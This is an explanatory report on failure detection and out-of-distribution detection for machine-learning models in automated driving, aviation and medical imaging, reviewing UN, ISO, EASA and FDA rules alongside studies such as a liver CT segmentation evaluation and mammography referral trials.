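In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, voted for two parallel sets of rules on automated driving. One, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, was adopted on June 24 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A global technical regulation is a template that each country may turn into law (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The United States, China and Canada take part in that system. The other, UN Regulation No. 185,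 will bind the countries that apply it, which are likely to include EU members, Japan and South Korea.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. According to a notice by the United Nations (2026) dated July 30, it takes effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. The earliest it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027.

Both sets of rules cover systems that perform the whole driving task within an ODD, including those that may ask a person to take over. Manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do this mainly with a safety case, along with audits, simulations and tests on tracks and roads.

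Published summaries of the rules show no explicit requirement for OOD detection or failure detection. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the January draft of the global regulation, quotes a requirement to "detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to driving. A car that misses a pedestrian violates this requirement, but the rule does not specify how the car should detect its error. According to Sidley, the draft also sets no quantitative performance requirements and does not prescribe any particular technology.

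The draft does contain some numbers, such as a deceleration of 4 m/s² in a table on fallbacks, set by a May 2026 amendment summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). But a braking limit does not set how often a monitor may miss an error or raise a false alarm.

Manufacturers must describe the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to work, including its roads, places, weather, lighting and traffic. Some systems, but not all, rely on a "fallback user", a person who must take over on request. The security company AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that if no fallback user is available or the user does not respond, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state. A UK paper summarized by GlobalAutoRegs lists leaving the ODD among the reasons for doing so. A car can respond reliably to leaving the ODD only if the exit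 is detected, so some monitoring of the ODD is needed in practice.

The rules also require manufacturers to monitor cars on the road and report safety problems. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* covers reports of systems operating outside their ODD. Another proposal covers performance problems inside the ODD that create an unreasonable risk, which could include a detector that repeatedly misses pedestrians in clear weather. This monitoring detects failures across a fleet over months, so it helps future passengers and pedestrians more than those at risk when a failure occurs.

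Manufacturers may be able to find such problems without knowing the ground truth for every image. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested simple risk measures on driving data that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 88.3%, and the estimated time to collision with an AUROC of 83.2%. A model update that made short distances more common would deserve investigation even if no crash had occurred.

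Several questions about fallbacks are still open. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group proposed clarifying that a car must reach a mitigated risk condition if there is too little time for the user to take over. The UK has asked what a car should do and record after leaving its operational design domain (ODD). WP.29 plans to adopt its guidance on the rules in March 2027, and a working group has until January 2029 to propose changes.

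That group will also consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model performs the entire driving task. Japan has pointed out that these systems give limited insight into how they reach decisions. They may also be harder to monitor, because a model that goes directly from images to steering need not produce a list of detected pedestrians to compare with radar.

National rules for automated driving differ. China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. It requires the car to perform a minimum-risk maneuver if a fallback user does not take over. The United States had no federal safety rule in force as of May 2026. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027.

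### Industry standards for errors without a fault

Traditional safety engineering focuses on broken parts, but a detector can miss a pedestrian while every part works as designed. The industry standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses this kind of hazard. Developers who follow it look for conditions in which a function is insufficient, reduce the resulting risk, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The European Commission's 2022 regulation similarly defines "operational safety" to include hazards from missed or false detections and from fog, rain, shadows and sunlight, even when nothing in the system is faulty.

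ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this kind of reasoning to AI in road vehicles, including the choice of training data and the monitoring of models in use. Both documents leave developers to set acceptance criteria for their own systems rather than setting a universal miss rate for failure or OOD detectors. If a developer concludes that a detector is necessary, the reason will come from the analysis of a particular vehicle.

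Regulators may continue to favor this approach. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed supervising automotive AI through the manufacturer's internal processes, including its control of data, testing and monitoring. The proposal draws on ISO 21448 and would not require separate AI tests for each product. Such supervision is easier to apply to a model that changes often, but its outcome depends heavily on how critically auditors examine the manufacturer's evidence.

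### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closer to asking for both kinds of detection in its 2024 concept paper, which gives guidance on machine learning that assists people or works with them. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026), the guidance identifies the model's input, output, and internal representation of the situation as things to monitor during use. Some of these are "anticipated" objectives, which EASA expects to develop further. Dario and colleagues also cite the concept paper as support for OOD monitoring.

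Input monitoring covers the operational design domain (ODD) and can include out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, while output monitoring is closer to failure detection. The concept paper is guidance and does not bind developers as a regulation would. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation but is not binding either.

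Valentin and colleagues developed a monitor for the internal representation of their landing model. The model estimates the positions of the runway's corners, from which software can calculate where the aircraft is. An error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of meters. The model outputs coordinates, so it has no softmax probability over classes to use as a confidence score.

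The researchers broke down the model's features into 512 simpler patterns. They took the patterns that responded similarly across images from four sources to represent content, such as the edges of a runway, and the rest to represent style, such as haze or color. Their monitor checks 34 of the patterns, most of them content, and rejects an image if the model appears to have detected too little of what the task requires.

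The monitor had an AUROC of 96% on a dataset that the researchers built for the purpose. They call a rejected image "out of model scope", but they use the term more narrowly than Guérin and colleagues do. A prediction can pass this check and still be wrong, because a model can find the runway's edges but misplace a corner.

Aviation's safety target for large transport aircraft is no more than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours, according to Valentin and colleagues. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. The world's airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year, so if every flight lasted two hours and carried the same system, collecting that many hours would take more than 37 years.

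This target applies to the aircraft's systems as a whole, so engineers have to work out what it implies for a monitor. If a landing model made a potentially catastrophic error once in 1,000 flight hours and a monitor were the only safeguard, the monitor could miss no more than one such error in a million. The three monitors that Dario and colleagues combined missed about half of all errors, though most of those errors would not be catastrophic. For the foreseeable future, such a landing system will need independent instruments or pilots who can land without it.

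### When the driver is the fallback

The new UN driving rules do not cover driver assistance systems, which require a person to supervise the car at all times. A separate UN regulation, reproduced by EUR-Lex, states that these systems assist drivers but never replace them, so the driver remains responsible for controlling the car and, in principle, detects the system's failures.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a system of this kind, relies mainly on cameras. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after four crashes in which the system was in use and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles and was meant in part to assess whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately.

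Detecting poor camera visibility is mainly a problem of monitoring operating conditions, which should be easier than predicting that a detector will miss an ordinary pedestrian in good light. A car can check for a loss of contrast across the whole image or compare its camera data with another sensor's. If it does neither, the driver has to notice that conditions are too poor for the cameras and that the car has not reacted. A driver who trusts the system may notice too late.

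## Guidelines and evidence in medical diagnosis

When a hospital rejects a model's prediction, the fallback is usually a clinician who would have read the image anyway and can often take minutes or hours, whereas a self-driving car has only seconds to find a fallback. Rejecting a prediction is therefore safer in a hospital than on the road, but each rejection reduces the time the model saves.

### From the scanner to the clinician

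A hospital that uses the chest X-ray model might first have software check whether each image is suitable. The software can read the body part and the patient's age from the image file, measure sharpness, and calculate an OOD score. If the image fails, a technician repeats the exposure or a radiologist reads the image without the model. If it passes, the model makes a prediction and the failure detector scores that prediction. The hospital uses predictions that score above the rejection threshold and sends the other images to a radiologist, preferably without showing the model's prediction, to reduce automation bias.

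If a hospital uses a model to move urgent X-rays to the front of the queue, an image the model rejects should keep at least the place it would have had without the model. If the software leaves rejected images at the back, a patient with a collapsed lung could wait longer than if the hospital had no model.

Different sources of failure call for different checks.

| Source of failure | Example | Check most likely to help |
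|---|---|---|
| Another scanner | A portable machine produces unusual contrast | Scanner type in the image file, or OOD detection |
| Poor image quality | The patient moved | Image-quality check |
| Different patients | A model trained on adults receives a child's X-ray | Age in the patient's record |
| Disease absent from training | Tuberculosis | OOD detection |
| Ordinary hard case | Faint pneumonia | Failure detection |

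A change in the patient population can cause failures even if each image resembles the training data. Suppose a model detects 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of patients without pneumonia. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, half of its positive results are correct. At a clinic where only 1% have it, about 8% are correct. An OOD detector that checks individual X-rays may not detect this change, so the clinic has to compare a sample of results with confirmed diagnoses.

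### Nine scores on six kinds of medical image

Most images a hospital model receives will resemble its training data, and it will still misclassify some of them. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tested how well confidence scores find these errors. It compared softmax confidence with eight other scores, including DOCTOR, ConfidNet, Trust Score, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles. Three datasets contained tiny images of colon tissue, kidney cells and abdominal organs. The others contained larger chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds and retina photographs.

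The researchers compared different scores using the same classifier wherever possible, so that a better classifier would not be mistaken for a better detector. No score consistently beat softmax confidence. They repeated most of the comparison with two other network designs and got the same result.

The scores were useful but far from sufficient. Their AUROC for detecting errors was above 75% on every dataset, but at a false-alarm rate of 20%, they missed a large share of the errors on most datasets. For a model that misreads 50 of 1,000 X-rays, that false-alarm rate means 190 of the 950 correct readings would be referred unnecessarily.

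Trust Score did especially badly on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the features of different classes overlapped. Ensembles did not detect errors consistently better than softmax, but they made fewer errors. On abdominal organs, they raised accuracy from 90.2% to 92.1%. If both methods miss the same share of their errors, about a fifth fewer errors go undetected with the ensemble, so a hospital might still prefer it.

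Later studies have mostly supported these results. In the FD-Shifts benchmark, softmax was again hard to beat on familiar images. Bungert and colleagues found no score that reliably prevented silent failures on shifted medical images.

A rejection threshold on softmax confidence can miss every error of one type when a model has only two labels and the cutoff between them is not 0.5. Bernhardt and colleagues chose the cutoffs for pneumonia and diabetic eye disease to give a false-positive rate of 20%. If a model labels an X-ray "pneumonia" when its probability is at least 0.3, an X-ray with a probability of 0.35 gets that label with a confidence of 0.35, and one with a probability of 0.25 gets "no pneumonia" with a confidence of 0.75. A rejection threshold of 0.6 withholds the first answer and accepts the second. It accepts every "no pneumonia" answer, because their confidence is always above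 0.7, so it never catches a missed pneumonia. A separate threshold for each label would avoid this.

### When an outline counts as a failure

Many medical models perform segmentation, which means they outline an organ or a lesion instead of naming a disease. The model labels every voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel) as inside or outside the structure. Almost every outline differs from an expert's in a few voxels, so nearly all would fail if any difference counted as a failure.

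The usual measure of quality is the Dice score, which is twice the volume shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their volumes. It is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. If a model outlines a 1,500-milliliter liver but misses 60 milliliters at the tip of one lobe, the Dice score is 2 × 1,440 / (1,440 + 1,500), or 0.98. Whether this outline has failed depends on its use. It is good enough for estimating the liver's volume, but it could be dangerous for planning surgery if the missing tip contains a tumor.

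Failure detection also works differently for segmentation than for classification. A classifier gives one confidence score per image, while a segmentation model gives one per voxel, so developers have to decide how to combine millions of scores. Most voxels are far from any boundary and easy to label, so a simple average can be high even when the outline is bad. The model may also assign high confidence to the voxels of a liver lobe that it has wrongly left out.

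### A liver model in routine use

*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas was already using. The study was retrospective, so it used existing scans and did not change anyone's care. The researchers set thresholds on 400 patients, then tested them on another 400 from the center's internal database and 100 from an external database. The scans came from 73 sites in eight countries.

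Routine scans have no correct outline to compare with, so the researchers asked clinicians to judge the model's outlines. For the scans used to set thresholds, one radiologist called an outline a failure if at least 10% of the liver's slices needed editing. For the test scans, three readers scored each outline from 1 to 5, and an outline was a failure if most of them gave it 3 or below, meaning it needed major editing. Thirteen of the internal outlines and 5 of the external ones were failures. The most common problem was an enlarged left lobe that the model only partly outlined. Other failures involved cysts, tumors and swollen stomachs.

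The model consists of five networks trained on different portions of the data. Two of the six detectors compare the five outlines that the networks produce for each scan. Pairwise Dice averages the Dice scores of the ten possible pairs. Pairwise surface Dice, which Bennett and colleagues developed, measures how much of the outlines' surfaces lies within 2 millimeters of each other, which makes it more sensitive to errors at the edges. The ensemble method in the table measures disagreement voxel by voxel.

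| Detector | Internal failures caught | Internal false-alarm rate | External failures caught | External false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 7 of 13 | 20% | 2 of 5 | 48% |
| Energy | 4 of 13 | 15% | 0 of 5 | 40% |
| Temperature scaling | 2 of 13 | 4% | 1 of 5 | 17% |
| Ensemble | 10 of 13 | 37% | 5 of 5 | 46% |
| Pairwise Dice | 11 of 13 | 23% | 5 of 5 | 24% |
| Pairwise surface Dice | 13 of 13 | 12% | 5 of 5 | 23% |

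Softmax confidence, which is hard to beat in classification, did poorly here, with an AUROC of 64% on internal scans compared with 97% for pairwise surface Dice. Comparing the outlines takes little extra computation because the model already runs all five networks.

The detector caught all 18 failures, which is encouraging but does not prove that it rarely misses one. A detector that missed 15% of failures would still have about a 5% chance of catching 18 in a row. The new detector caught more failures than pairwise Dice and the ensemble, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. It was significantly better than both when the researchers took false alarms into account.

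Even the best detector raised mostly false alarms. It flagged about 59 of the 400 internal scans, and 13 of those were failures. Reviewing 59 outlines is still much less work than reviewing 400. At the same threshold, it flagged about 27 of 100 external scans because the false-alarm rate nearly doubled.

The results also depend on who defines failure. The most experienced radiologist considered about 10% of the internal outlines (roughly 40) failures, three times as many as the majority did. A detector that catches every failure the majority identified could still miss some that this radiologist would want to fix.

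Bennett and colleagues warn that the thresholds may stop working when developers update the model. The threshold for pairwise surface Dice flags a scan when average disagreement exceeds 0.33%. Retraining could make the five networks agree more closely even on scans they get wrong, so that the threshold misses most failures, or it could make them agree less and increase false alarms. To set a new threshold, the hospital needs new examples of failures, which become harder to find as the model improves. At the internal failure rate of about 3%, a radiologist would have to review roughly 1,500 outlines to find 50 failures.

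### Shifts in 3D scans

*Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023) tested whether detectors could recognize unfamiliar scans, whereas the liver study judged detectors by whether the outline was usable. The researchers trained one model to outline lung nodules in chest CT scans and another to outline a benign tumor of the hearing nerve in brain MRI scans. They then tested the detectors on scans from other scanners, patient groups and body parts, and on artificially damaged images.

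On average, the best existing detector missed 31% of unfamiliar scans when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. It compares a network's features for a scan with those of the most similar training scan. A much simpler method, which the researchers devised as a baseline, missed 25%. It counts the voxels at each brightness level, without using the network, and finds the training scan with the most similar counts.

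The table compares these two detectors with Monte Carlo dropout. It also gives the average Dice score of the models' outlines, which was 0.50 on familiar chest scans and 0.92 on familiar brain scans.

| Unfamiliar scans | Dice score | Missed by dropout | Missed by network features | Missed by brightness counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT, other scanners | 0.18 | 89% | 89% | 88% |
| CT of the abdomen | 0.03 | 89% | 13% | 51% |
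| CT of the head | 0.21 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Brain MRI, other scanners | 0.89 | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Brain MRI, another tumor | 0.86 | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Brain MRI, healthy people | 0.85 | 88% | 0% | 0% |

When the scanner changed for chest CT, the outlines became much worse, but the three detectors missed almost nine in ten of the scans, and the best detector in the study missed 73%. When the scanner changed for brain MRI, two detectors flagged every scan even though the outlines were nearly as good as before. How easily a shift is detected is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does. Vasiliuk and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets may differ in more than their scanners, but a hospital that receives scans from elsewhere would face the same mixture of differences.

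The scans of healthy people are a clear example of unfamiliar inputs that a model can handle. They contain no tumor, so the correct outline is empty. The Dice scores suggest the model produced an empty outline for about 85% of them. A perfect OOD detector would reject all of these correct results. Vasiliuk and colleagues argue that rejecting a correct result should count as an error.

### Tumor types absent from training

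The case for OOD detection is stronger when the right diagnosis is not among the model's labels. Some laboratories classify tumors by DNA methylation, chemical marks on DNA whose pattern varies between tumor types. A classifier trained on a fixed list of types may assign a tumor of an unlisted type to a listed one with high confidence, and the patient may then receive the wrong treatment.

Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) developed a detector for this problem in *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*. It finds the main direction of the training samples' features for each known tumor type, and flags a new sample if its features do not line up with any of these directions. When the network was trained on sarcomas (cancers of soft tissue and bone) and tested with brain tumors as the unfamiliar samples, the detector's AUROC was 97.5%.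 A nearest-neighbor detector reached 97.4%, but Mahalanobis distance reached only 60.7%.

They also collected 33 clinical samples of tumors from outside the training data, all of which a classifier in clinical use had misclassified. On these samples, the average AUROC was 97.6%. This is better evidence than a test with unrelated images, because these samples had caused real errors. But because the researchers chose only misclassified samples, the result does not show how often the detector would stop an error among all the samples a laboratory receives. It also does not cover mistakes on tumor types the classifier was trained on.

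### Referral, errors and workload

A failure detector can make a model look much more accurate by referring a large share of cases to clinicians. *Failure Detection in Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging* (Ahmed, Dera and colleagues, 2022) tested networks that estimate their own uncertainty on images of colon tissue, skin lesions and abdominal organs with artificial noise added. Withholding uncertain predictions raised accuracy by 16% to 24% on average, but the networks withheld predictions for just over half of all images. This was a laboratory test, and no clinician read the images left without a prediction.

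In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated referral on past mammograms from Germany. The model decided the cases it was confident about, and the radiologists' original decisions were used for the rest. Although the model alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, the combination detected 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than a radiologist alone and correctly cleared 1.0 percentage point more of the women without cancer. In a test at centers that had not supplied training data, the model decided 63% of the mammograms. A model that is less accurate than clinicians overall can therefore still help them if its confidence is a good indicator of which cases it gets right.

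Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) developed CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right at each level of the model's score. In a simulation with British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% compared with the usual reading by two radiologists, without missing more cancers.

Both studies were retrospective, so they did not measure how referral affects the way radiologists read. The radiologists had read the mammograms without knowing which ones a model would later refer. In live care, they would see harder cases on average and might guess that the model had found something doubtful. They could become more careful, or more tired from reading so many hard cases in a row.

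The German PRAIM study, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues published in 2025, is one of two large studies that have tested related systems in live care. Its software marked mammograms that it classified as normal with high confidence, and warned radiologists when they passed over one that it rated highly suspicious. Among 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests when using it. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so some of the difference may have other causes.

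The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to the two groups. In one group, a model's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the radiologists also saw the model's marks on the images. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, where two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, and they did 44% fewer readings.

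These results support using a model's score to direct radiologists' attention. They are weaker support for relying on a failure detector, because radiologists read every mammogram in both studies and the MASAI score estimates the chance of cancer rather than the chance that the model is wrong. Neither study tested issuing results without a radiologist when the model is confident.

### What US regulators ask for

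The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic models as medical devices. It has authorized about 1,450 devices that use AI, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. An older device without a failure detector can therefore serve as the comparison for a new one.

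The most detailed guidance is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued as a draft in January 2025 and apparently still a draft in December 2026. FDA planned to finalize it in fiscal 2026 but put it on its "B-list" of documents to publish "as resources permit" (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*). In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was a priority for fiscal 2027. Even a final version would not bind manufacturers, who could satisfy the law in other ways.

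The draft recommends that manufacturers explain how they chose any thresholds and calibrated the model's output. It also recommends that their public summaries describe the statistical confidence of predictions where this applies. These recommendations do not require a model to withhold uncertain answers.

FDA's draft guidance asks manufacturers to describe any software that checks input quality. Its sample public summary describes a heart-recording device that displays an error message instead of a result when a recording fails such a check. The draft also warns that a quality check may make a model look better than it is by discarding images that are difficult rather than poor in quality. This warning applies to every detector in this field.

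Suppose two skin-disease apps use the same model and each receives 1,000 photographs. App A rejects 200 and is right on 760 of the other 800, an accuracy of 95%. App B rejects 50 and is right on 855 of the other 950, an accuracy of 90%. App A's accuracy is higher only because it answers fewer difficult cases. The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected images and recalculating the results with every rejected image counted as a failure. App A's accuracy then falls to 76% and App B's to 85.5%.

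The FDA also advises testing clinicians and the device together when clinicians will make the final decision. This matters for a device that refers cases to clinicians, because testing the model alone cannot show whether they handle those cases well.

The draft goes furthest on monitoring. FDA thinks a good monitoring plan should look for changes in accuracy and their possible causes, such as different patients, altered inputs or missing data, and specify how the manufacturer will respond. Monitors like D3M, which track disagreement among alternative models, could form part of such a plan. But FDA generally does not require a plan for 510(k) devices unless special rules for that type of device do. It can make a plan a condition of approval for the riskiest devices.

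Manufacturers are legally required to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. This requirement is of limited help with silent failures, because manufacturers can't report errors that no one has noticed.

In September 2025, FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, by Yoo and Bailey, summarizes the topics, which included the measures that hospitals and manufacturers use, the role of expert review, and the signs of deterioration that should trigger further checks. The request created no duties, and comments closed on December 1, 2025. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has since required FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee such devices after deployment.

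A separate US policy could make it easier to keep thresholds up to date. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes future modifications and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Manufacturers could presumably use such a plan to reset a detector's threshold after each model update, if the plan specifies how many new failures they will collect and what recall the detector must reach.

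FDA had apparently authorized no devices based on generative AI by June 2026. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate such devices and asked for views on topics including monitoring after they go on sale.

### FUTURE-AI

Clinicians and researchers have also written guidelines. The best known is FUTURE-AI, which Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2025 after consulting 117 experts from 50 countries. It has 30 recommendations under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability.

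The recommendations on traceability come closest to requiring detection. They call for quality control of an AI tool's inputs and outputs, and for periodic audits and updates. A developer could check the inputs with OOD detection and the outputs with a confidence score. Under the recommendations on robustness, developers should identify in advance how real data may vary, for example between scanners, and test the tool against that variation. Such testing would have exposed the chest CT model's weakness on other scanners before it was used on patients, even though the OOD detectors mostly did not detect the change of scanner.

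| Document | Uncertainty | Unsuitable inputs | Monitoring in use | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft, January 2025 | Explain thresholds, calibration and statistical confidence | Describe quality checks and analyze rejected cases | Recommends a plan, which some devices must have | No |
| FDA request for comment, September 2025 | Asks how to measure reliability | Asks about data quality | Asks about methods, triggers and responses | No |
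| FUTURE-AI, 2025 | Quality control of outputs | Quality control of inputs | Periodic audits and updates | No |

From August 2028, the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will add binding duties for many diagnostic models. Until then, a hospital that wants more protection can write it into the purchase contract, for example by requiring the supplier to measure the detector's recall and false-alarm rate on the hospital's own scans before the model goes into use and after every update.
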